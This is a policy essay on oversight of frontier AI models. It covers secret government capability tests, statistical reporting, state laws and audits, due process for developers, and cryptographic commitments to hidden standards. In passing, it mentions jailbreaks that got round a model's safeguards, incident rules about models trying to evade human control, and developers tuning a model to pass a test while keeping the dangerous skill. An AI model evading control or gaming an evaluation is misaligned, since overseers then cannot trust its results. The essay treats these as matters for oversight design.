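The agency could use bands and announce that it reviewed 6 to 10 models and found 1 to 5 of them covered. This would protect Cedar, but the public would learn very little. The share of models covered could be anywhere from 10% (one of ten) to 83% (five of six), when the true figure is 56%. The number of covered models could also rise from one to five the next year without changing the published report. The bands of 100 used in surveillance law would be useless here, since "0 to 99" would not reveal whether the agency had reviewed any models.

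Delay works better than bands. The agency could count a model only after its general release, or two years after the decision if the developer never releases it. Suppose Cedar's model is still with its trusted partners when the agency writes its report on 2027. The published version might contain the following:

| Item | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Models reviewed in 2027 and since released | 8 |
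| Covered | 4 |
| Average length of review | 12 days |
| Longest review | 21 days |
| Reviewed models not yet counted | 0 to 3 |
| Reporting deadlines extended or waived | 0 |

The last item adapts a proposal by De Mooy, who wants a public log of any waivers or extensions the reviewing authority receives instead of reporting. Since anyone can now use the eight models, the agency could also name them and publish the outcome for each. De Mooy would probably still find this too cautious, because she thinks classification should protect technical findings but never the existence, duration or outcome of a review.

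If Cedar never releases its model, the public will not learn of the decision for two years. UK AISI estimates that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would double five times in those two years. The agency should therefore send the full table to the congressional committees immediately, so that somebody can act on it while it is still relevant.

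Even complete figures would not settle whether the agency treats developers equally. Three of Alder's four models are covered, compared with one of Birch's three, which might look like bias against Alder. But suppose the agency had picked the four covered models out of these seven at random. There are 35 ways to do this. Twelve of them include three of Alder's models and one of Birch's, and one includes all four of Alder's, so the chance that Alder gets at least three is

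(12 + 1) / 35 = 37%

A gap this large is therefore weak evidence of bias. Even if all four covered models were Alder's, which would happen by chance only 3% of the time, the reason might be that Alder builds more capable models. Only the test logs could show whether this is true, and with nine reviews a year, an auditor could read all of them.

### What developers must publish

Developers have their own publication duties, which partly overlap with the secret benchmark. Several of these duties are modeled on those in California's SB 53. That law's main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenues above $500 million, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

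Each of these companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company defines the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helps with a biological weapon or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

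A developer may remove passages from these documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and keep the full text for five years.

This rule is better than an unconditional right to redact because readers can see that something is missing and ask about it. But companies can still be evasive. One might explain that it removed two paragraphs about hacking tests because they describe unfixed flaws, while another might cite only national security and argue that any further detail would defeat the purpose of the redaction. The law does not require an official to routinely compare the published version with the original, so the retention rule is useful mainly if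 the state's attorney general later investigates a company and asks for the original.

SB 53 can give the public a partial substitute for the NSA's secret results. A developer's own test results are not classified, and if Cedar tests its model's hacking skills under its own framework, it must publish a summary of the results when it releases the model. Those results would be only roughly comparable to the NSA's, because Cedar chooses its own tests and thresholds. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

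It is less clear whether a developer has to mention the NSA's review. The NSA's test is not an assessment under the developer's own framework. But the developer must also summarize how far "third-party evaluators" were involved in its work, and a government tester could count as one. If so, the developer could still redact the result to comply with federal secrecy law. It would then have to describe the redaction as far as secrecy allowed, and that description might reveal that the government had tested the model.

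The California law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This could matter if developers use government review to sell their models. De Mooy suggests letting developers tell customers that their models successfully completed the review, as an incentive to take part. But Executive Order 14409 has no failing grade, so a developer could truthfully advertise a completed review of a model that the NSA considered dangerous. Any such advertisement should at least include the outcome.

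California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The public cannot obtain either kind of report under the state's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the office will produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents. It will have the same problem as the nine-model report, because a critical incident at one of a handful of companies may be easy to recognize, particularly if it has been in the news.

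New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will publish annual reports. An earlier version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have let the attorney general read a developer's safety plan with only the redactions that federal law required. That would have been a stronger check on unnecessary redactions than California's five-year retention rule. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the text much closer to California's.

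Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits from 2028, whereas California's SB 53 requires developers only to explain how they use outside assessors. California has since moved in the same direction. According to Crowell & Moring, laws signed there in October 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, developers give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety frameworks and model reports, without redactions unless national security law requires them. Developers publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. European readers may therefore see less than Californians do, but a regulator reads nearly everything and can notice if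 a summary is misleading. The national security exception could exclude an American developer's classified results, and the AI Office would then know no more about them than the public does.

### The White House Accord

At the federal level, outside audits rest on a voluntary promise. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

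- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

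This is how a company's accounts are usually checked, and it has the same advantage that managers are not the only judges of their own work. But the Accord has no legal force. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The Accord also does not name the auditors or set technical standards for what they must test. None of the four layers requires anyone to publish an auditor's report, so the public might learn that a company had hired an auditor but not what the auditor found.

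On December 3, officials and the companies set dates for some of these steps, according to a White House statement that CNA (2026) reported:

| Date | What the companies have agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing technical systems in unexpected ways |
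| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is odd because auditors normally measure a company against existing criteria. Hiring them early could be an advantage if they help write demanding standards, but they may then be less willing to criticize those standards later. The board committees could meet on the day the standards take effect, so they may have little to review at first. Because each company sets its own internal standards, one company could pass its audit with controls that another company's auditor would consider inadequate.

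The Accord does at least acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves.

### What an auditor without a clearance can check

The Accord's auditors will examine companies and may not have security clearances, but they could still check much of a developer's part in the classified review. Suppose an accounting firm audits Cedar. Its staff could compare the model Cedar submitted with the one it later released by using digital fingerprints, short codes computed from each file that change if anyone alters it. They could check whether Cedar removed the model's refusals before testing, if it had promised to, and whether government access ended after 30 days. They could also check whether Cedar's trusted partners were the ones officials had approved, unless officials had classified the list.

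The auditor could not recalculate the score, read the threshold or find out whether Alder's model had received the same treatment. If the NSA's letter to Cedar is classified, the auditor could not even confirm the result. Hiring staff with clearances might not solve this, because the agency could still decide that they had no need to know.

Financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence about something important must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Cedar's auditor could likewise honestly write: "Cedar submitted the model that it later released and gave the agency the access it had promised. We express no opinion on whether the model crossed the classified threshold." An auditor who instead wrote that Cedar "complies with federal safety requirements" would be giving customers an assurance without evidence for its most important part.

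Two auditors could divide the work. One, with access to the classified files, would check whether the testers followed the written procedure and report only a yes or no to Cedar's auditor. Cedar's auditor could rely on that answer and disclose that it had done so. GAO could do the classified check, since it has already audited a secret standard and published a version of its findings. Cryptographic proofs might eventually replace some of the trust this requires. Neither method would let Cedar's auditor judge whether the threshold was a good one.

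### The Great American AI Act

Congress has considered requiring outside audits. On June 4, 2026, two days after Trump signed his order, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo an audit twice a year. Private "independent verification organizations" certified by CAISI would carry out the audits.

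The draft relied heavily on CAISI, now CAISSI. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the center, about ten times its current budget. The extra money would help, but a center with so little independence could come under pressure to certify auditors that the administration or the largest companies prefer.

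The most disputed part of the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them. Labor unions and consumer groups opposed the bill within hours. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress replaced California's SB 53 with a weaker federal duty, the public could lose the summaries of test results that the state law now requires.

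The draft was later divided into 11 bills (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House Science Committee approved its share over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors introduced on July 23 (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). According to Saxena, it would require developers of frontier models to disclose details about the models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and let outside organizations check their work. At the September conference where Obernolte described his plans, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party audits.

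That support has not yet produced a law. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. On December 1, Lau and colleagues cited a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, so most of what California and Illinois require would stay in force. It would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

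The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, to take over the committee that handles it.

De Mooy describes the original draft as an attempt to address the accountability vacuum that Trump's order left. The draft would address only part of this problem, because its audits would examine developers and not the NSA. A verification organization could report that Cedar had followed its own safety plan without learning how the government had judged Cedar's model.

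Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that negotiators were considering in September whether to let the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test companies' products. Government employees could get clearances more easily than an accounting firm's staff, so they might be able to compare a developer's results with the classified results. But Trump suggested that he would not sign new AI rules and told reporters that existing law was adequate.

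### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days to issue regulations setting thresholds for the models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Agencies normally have to publish their regulations, so the bill could create a public capability threshold alongside the NSA's secret one.

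Developers of the designated models would have to report certain events to the Secretary within seven days or face fines of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation. These events include attempts by a model to evade human control, the theft of a model, and the discovery of capabilities that could seriously assist cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that learned from the NSA that its model was covered might therefore have to report it to the Commerce Department.

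The Secretary would then inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or ongoing and within 30 days otherwise. The ten include the chairs of both intelligence committees but not those of the armed services committees, which also oversee the NSA. The list also omits the committees' senior minority members, so a chair from the President's party could ignore a report that embarrassed the administration, although the minority leaders of both chambers would still receive it.

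The public would get almost no information under the bill, which exempts the reports from the Freedom of Information Act and state disclosure laws and does not require annual statistics. Governments could use the information in the reports to respond to a danger but not to regulate the developer that supplied it. The reason for these limits is sensible, since companies will report problems more readily if a report cannot be used against them. But that reason does not apply to anonymous totals like those California will start producing in 2027, and Congress could require such totals without discouraging companies from reporting.

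LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) listed no action on the bill in July beyond its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will expire in January unless Congress passes it.

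## Notice, reasons and appeal for AI developers

Annual reports and audits inform the public, but a developer whose model officials consider dangerous needs notice of their decision, the reasons for it, and an appeal to someone other than the official who made it. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company got about 90 minutes to comply, no detailed reasons and no independent appeal.

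### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to have a license to give any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Fable 5 was open to the general public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, available only to selected organizations, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The 90-minute figure comes from another law firm's analysis, Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

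The Commerce Department acted under export-control law, not the voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409, which agencies were still designing. It used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export and takes effect immediately, without public comment. The department had often sent such letters to companies that sell chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

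Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military uses the models made possible. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. It also said it had found a report that it believed was behind the directive, and had concluded that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things.

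The government's supporters describe a more serious danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to White House officials (Sy and Hudgins, PBS). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and not on a phone call. He also said that no other agency had reviewed the letter and that none needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

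Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. But the government's case for secrecy is weak here even if Sacks is correct about the danger. Anthropic already had the model and was the only company that could repair it, so it needed the details of the jailbreak more than anyone. Officials could have shared those details with Anthropic without publishing them.

An earlier review did not protect Anthropic either. The American and British governments had both examined Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank.

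On June 26 another letter from Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed restricted. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because officials could control who used it. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which he cited his department's evaluation of the risks the models "now presented".

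Anthropic had meanwhile added a new safeguard. It said that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", though the new one also blocked harmless programming requests more often (Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Lutnick did not say how strong a safeguard had to be, so other developers could learn little from the case about avoiding the same treatment.

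### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group instead of the public after talks with the administration. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes what appears to be the same release without naming the company. The developer said the government had requested the limit and knew who the partners were. It called the limit a "short-term step" while it helped officials develop the framework and a repeatable process for later releases.

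A request like this is harder to contest than Lutnick's letter. Anthropic could read the legal provisions he cited, and a court could decide whether they applied, but OpenAI had no order to appeal. It may have agreed because it shared the government's concerns, or because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. A written request stating the concern and the proposed end date would have helped outsiders tell which reason applied.

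### The senators' questions

Five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on August 3 about both cases. Their letter, which Sen. Adam Schiff's office (2026) published, accepts that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns. It asks nine questions, and four of them concern a developer's ability to contest a restriction:

- What process and standards do officials use to decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict?
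- Which laws will they rely on, and will they use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States?
- Can a company receive notice, submit technical evidence, protect its business secrets, and ask for reconsideration or appeal? How long do decisions take, and what are the rules in an emergency?
- What are the criteria for imposing, narrowing or lifting a restriction, and how will officials treat developers with similar models consistently?

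To answer the last question, officials would also have to distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a flaw that a developer can repair, and a capability that creates unacceptable risk. Anthropic and the government disagreed about this distinction. If officials had published it beforehand, the two sides could have argued about the evidence rather than the standard it had to meet.

The senators requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The administration does not appear to have answered publicly. It may have replied privately, but on October 6, a month after the deadline, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were again asking officials about the unreleased framework, this time about industry's influence on it. Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee,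 signed the August letter, which suggests that even a senior lawmaker with access to classified material did not know the rules.

### Why the order gives developers no enforceable right

Executive Order 14409 ends with a clause, routine in presidential orders, that rules out any enforceable right. So if the NSA Director never consulted the other officials named in the order, a developer could not ask a judge to enforce the consultation requirement. Agencies also keep their powers under other laws, so the order did not prevent Lutnick from sending his letter ten days after Trump signed the order.

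The clause cannot take away rights that come from the Constitution or a statute. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may not deprive a person or company of liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. Courts decide how much process is due by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake, the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interests, including secrecy. But a developer must first show that it has lost something the law protects. A finding that its model is covered does not by itself forbid the developer to do anything, and American courts generally do not treat damage to reputation alone as a loss of liberty or property.

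The Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn arbitrary agency decisions, has a similar limit, because the decision must be final and have legal consequences. A developer would have a stronger case if an agency used the finding to justify a restriction. An export control would be harder to challenge, though, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the act. The export regulations do let a company appeal a decision that directly harms it, but the appeal goes to the bureau's under secretary, so Anthropic would have had to ask Kessler to overrule his own boss.

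A company can still argue that an agency exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Anthropic did not sue over the June letter, but its customer Legion LegalTech did on June 23. Legion has employees in Canada and had been using Fable 5. Its legal argument is respectable, because users of a hosted model receive answers but never see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Mayer Brown notes that Commerce told companies in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the letter "standardless" but still finds the government's authority plausible, because a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology.

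After the controls were withdrawn, the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide. The Supreme Court limited that argument in 2024 in *FBI v. Fikre*, where the government had removed an American from the no-fly list and asked the courts to dismiss his case. The justices unanimously let the case continue because officials had not shown that they would not relist him for the same conduct. Donohue (2026) argues in the Stanford Law Review that courts have become less willing to defer to the government on national security. That trend may help developers, but a lawsuit would still take far longer than a review.

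### Access to the unclassified evidence

Courts have already decided what the government owes someone it has restricted on secret evidence. The plaintiff in *Ralls v. CFIUS* was an American company owned by two Chinese citizens. In 2012 Ralls bought four small companies that planned wind farms in Oregon, near a Navy training site. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases, considered the deal a security risk, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. He cited "credible evidence" of a threat but did not disclose it.

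The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2014 that Ralls had a right to notice of the proposed action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it, and a chance to rebut that evidence before the decision. Ralls had no right to see the classified evidence. Applied to Fable 5, this rule would have required the government to give Anthropic any unclassified report on the jailbreak and a chance to respond, so the company would not have had to guess which report mattered.

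The method fails when the important evidence is classified. If an agency classifies the test logs, the score and the threshold, a developer with the same right as Ralls might receive little more than its own emails to the agency. The agency could also disclose less by classifying more. Disclosure may also come too late to matter commercially. Ralls won its appeal almost two years after the President's order and settled with the government in 2015.

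### Unclassified summaries in the no-fly cases

The no-fly list names people the government bars from flying to, from or within the United States. Until 2015, an American who asked why they could not board a plane received a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list. In June 2014, Judge Anna Brown of the federal court in Oregon ruled in *Latif v. Holder* that this practice violated due process. She suggested that officials could write unclassified summaries of their reasons or show the classified reasons to lawyers with security clearances.

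The government now tells Americans it has barred from a flight whether they are on the No Fly List. If they ask for more, it gives them an unclassified summary of its reasons as far as it thinks security permits, and sometimes it gives none. They can reply in writing, and the head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision. Officials see the full file, and a judge may read it in private if the person sues. The Ninth Circuit upheld this process in 2019, in a case where the government had withheld some of its reasons.

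When most of a file is secret, a summary is more useful than the unclassified evidence because it can describe the secret part. But the agency writes the summary, so if the file contains a mistake, the summary will repeat it. Such a mistake can be simple. In 2004, an FBI agent put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the no-fly list because he misunderstood a form and checked the wrong boxes. She sued in 2006, but the error came out only in 2013. A summary stating that the FBI had nominated her would have been accurate but would not have helped her, because someone independent had to look at the form to find the error.

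### Special advocates in Britain

In Britain, a special advocate is an independent lawyer with a security clearance who can read secret evidence and represents the interests of a person excluded from closed hearings. Parliament created the role in 1997, originally for deportation cases that involved secret evidence. The advocate can argue that evidence is wrong, or that the government could safely disclose more of it. But after reading the secret material, the advocate normally may not discuss the case with the excluded person without permission. For example, an advocate may read that a suspect met a terrorist on a certain evening and be unable to ask the suspect where they were.

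In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set a minimum level of disclosure for secret evidence in *AF (No 3)*, a case about control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects. The Law Lords ruled that suspects must learn enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions, even if the secret evidence against them is strong. The government then revoked some orders rather than disclose more. This is an important drawback, because an AI agency that had to reveal an attack method to keep a finding about a dangerous model might drop the finding instead.

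The minimum also does not apply in every case. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court refused to extend it automatically to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was claiming discrimination, because he faced no restriction on his liberty. A developer in a similar system might get an advocate without being guaranteed a summary.

British courts have nevertheless helped a company that the government restricted on security grounds. In 2009 the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because it feared the bank was financing Iran's nuclear program. The Supreme Court overturned the ban in 2013. A majority held that the Treasury should have given the bank a chance to respond first, and that it had not justified singling out one bank for a risk that other Iranian banks shared. The court held its first closed hearing for the case, but the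 secret material made no difference to the result. Anthropic's complaint that GPT-5.5 could do the same things as Fable 5 is similar to the bank's objection to being singled out, and a court might be able to assess much of it from public evidence.

In cases about AI tests, a special advocate would need help from an engineer with a security clearance, because a lawyer who is good at cross-examining spies may not notice that a test log is missing some attempts.

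### A designation from notice to appeal

An AI agency could combine the three methods. In this invented example, the agency behind the water-utility standard counts 34 networks breached by a model from the developer Cedar, above the secret threshold of 30. Under the public version of the standard, only breaches without human help count, and the agency head decides on the score alone. Days are counted from the agency's provisional finding.

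| Day | What happens | What Cedar learns | Who sees the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agency gives notice that it intends to designate the model as covered. | The date of the test and the exact version that the agency tested | The testers and the agency head |
| 2 | The agency hands over its unclassified evidence and a summary of the classified evidence. | The model breached 25 to 40 networks, in ten attempts each, mostly with stolen passwords. Testers sometimes answered its questions. | The testers, the agency head and a special advocate with an engineer |
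| 5 | Cedar replies that the testers' answers may count as human help. | Nothing new | The same people |
| 8 | The advocate reports that testers' hints contributed to six of the 34 breaches. | Some breaches are in dispute. | The same people |
| 11 | The agency repeats the test on those six networks without hints. | The new result is in the same range. | The same people |
| 12 | The agency head makes a final decision in writing. | The decision and an unclassified version of the reasons | The same people and, if Cedar appeals, an independent panel |
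| 20 | The panel decides the appeal. | The outcome and which rule the agency broke, if any | The panel |

The summary gave Cedar enough information to ask the right question but not to answer it. The advocate could answer it, but might not have thought to look for hints without Cedar's reply. Without the six disputed breaches, the score is 28. The designation stands only if the model breaches at least two of the six networks in the new test, which would bring the score to at least 30.

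Suppose the model breaches only one, for a total of 29, and the agency head designates it anyway because of an intelligence report that a criminal gang wants it. The panel should overturn the designation, because only the score counts under the published rule. The panel does not have to decide whether the gang is dangerous. If the agency head thinks intelligence should matter, the agency can change the rule for future models, or another agency can openly use a different law.

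Some dangers require action in less than 12 days. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, proposes a new agency in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). The agency could start a 72-hour emergency review of a specific claim, followed by a temporary order. It would have to issue a written determination within 30 days, and the order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. Courts could review the result. Rasser also wants remedies to match the danger, so a narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring.

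The 30-day limit alone would not have helped Anthropic, since the June controls lasted only 18 days. The 72-hour review would have mattered more, because it would have given somebody other than Amazon, Anthropic or Lutnick time to check whether the jailbreak was serious before millions of people lost access. But three days is a long time to leave a dangerous model online, so an emergency rule should probably allow officials to impose a narrower restriction while they check.

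### Whether explanations help developers evade the test

Officials could object that developers can learn how to pass from any explanation. If Cedar learns that its model mostly used stolen passwords, it could train the model to refuse or fail at such attacks and then resubmit it.

If Cedar really removes the dangerous skill, the water utilities are safer, which is what the government should want. But Cedar might instead tune the model to the test and leave the skill intact. A list of the 34 breached networks would help it do this far more than one sentence about passwords would, so the agency should explain results by type of attack, not by task.

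The agency can also use new networks to check for evasion. Suppose Cedar resubmits its model, which now breaches 18 of the 50 original networks. The agency then tests the model on 50 new networks of equal difficulty, on which no developer has received feedback, and the model breaches 33. If its true success rate were the same on both sets, a gap this large would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand. The agency would have good evidence that Cedar had tuned the model to the old test. New networks cost money to build, so the agency might allow each model one resubmission and charge for more.

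The objection is strongest for jailbreaks and secret intelligence. An agency should not give a developer an intercepted message just because it influenced the decision. But a developer needs to know how a jailbreak works to block it, and withholding the method leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it.

### Whether a voluntary scheme owes a hearing

Officials might reasonably argue that they don't owe a developer a hearing over the NSA's review, since the developer can decline to take part. This is a strong legal argument under the order's text, because the review takes nothing away from the developer, which can release its model even if it disagrees with the result.

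The government's conduct has weakened this argument. In July, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau could restrict a model's spread if its developer ignored the order's process, S&P Global reported. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official had told Axios that, before sending the June letter, the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause its release. A scheme is not fully voluntary if officials suggest that those who stay out may face export controls. Kessler's remark does not prove that the bureau would restrict a model just because its developer refused a review, but a cautious company would take the possibility seriously.

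*Ralls* also offers some support. In 2012, companies generally did not have to notify CFIUS of a purchase, and Ralls completed its deal without doing so. The government argued that Ralls had given up any right to due process by not notifying CFIUS first. The court disagreed, because the rules allowed a company to seek approval after a purchase. By the same reasoning, a developer that skips a voluntary review should not lose its right to contest a later restriction. The comparison is limited, since Ralls had been ordered to sell its property and a developer with a covered model has not.

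Even if the law requires no hearing, the government has practical reasons to offer one. It reviews few models a year, so the cost would be small. Developers also have less reason to volunteer a model if an unexplained mistake could delay its release or frighten its customers. The largest companies can already call an official and ask what went wrong, so a written procedure would help smaller developers most.

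## Verifying a secret test without disclosing it

A special advocate or an appeal panel can check a secret test on behalf of everyone else, but outsiders still have to trust whoever holds the clearance. Cryptography and special hardware can replace some of that trust. How much they can replace depends on which of three claims an outsider wants to check:

1. The agency fixed the standard before it tested the model.
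2. The agency applied the same standard to every developer.
3. The standard measures the danger it is supposed to measure.

If the agency lowers its threshold from 35 to 30 after Cedar's model breaches 34 of the 50 simulated water utilities, it did not fix the standard in advance. If it allows Cedar's model ten attempts at each network and Alder's only three, it has not applied the same standard to both. And if none of the 50 networks resembles a real utility, the test does not measure the danger, however carefully the agency runs it.

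As Hickok pointed out, Executive Order 14409 gives outsiders no way to check any of this. But the agency could keep the standard secret and still let them check whether it applies the standard consistently.

### Committing to a standard in advance

An agency can prove that it has not changed its standard by publishing a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The method needs a hash function, a public formula that computes a file's digital fingerprint, or hash. With a good function, nobody knows how to work backward from the hash to the file, or how to find two files with the same hash. The agency would take five steps:

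1. It writes the standard in a file, S.
2. It generates a long random number, r.
3. It joins the two and computes the hash, h = H(S ‖ r).
4. It publishes h before it receives the model, and keeps S and r secret.
5. When it declassifies the standard, it publishes S and r. Anyone can then compute the hash again and compare it with h.

Without the random number r, the agency could inadvertently reveal the threshold. Suppose it publishes the hash of the threshold alone, and everyone knows that the threshold is a whole number from 0 to 100. An outsider can hash all 101 possibilities on a laptop and see which one matches. If r is 256 bits long, the outsider would have to try each threshold with about 10⁷⁷ random numbers, which no computer could do. A longer document also needs the random number if outsiders can guess everything in it except the threshold.

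The agency should make separate commitments to the tasks, the elicitation method and the threshold. It could then reveal the threshold after two years, when most new models are far above it, and keep the tasks classified.

The wider idea comes from *Accountable Algorithms* by Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), a law review article about computerized decisions such as which tax returns to audit. The article argues that a government can keep a decision rule secret and still prove that it applied the rule consistently. It suggests publishing commitments somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or the Federal Register, and opening them to a court if someone challenges a decision. A court or GAO could therefore check a classified AI standard long before the default ten-year term ends.

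An agency could still cheat by publishing three hashes, for thresholds of 25, 30 and 35, and later opening only the convenient one. To prevent this, it should number its commitments and say which one is in force. It could also lose the random number, or commit to a file of nonsense. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body should then assume the worst about the missing file, much as courts do when someone destroys evidence. Depositing a copy of S and r with GAO on the first day would be safer.

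Anthropic has already used commitments for dangerous cyber information. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues published 15 hashes in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. The hashes were of reports and attack programs for flaws that software makers had not yet fixed. The researchers promised to replace each hash with the document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the maker. They acknowledged that a hash proves nothing about the contents of a file, which "could be empty". An AI agency's commitment would have the same weakness, and for much longer if the agency waited ten years to open it.

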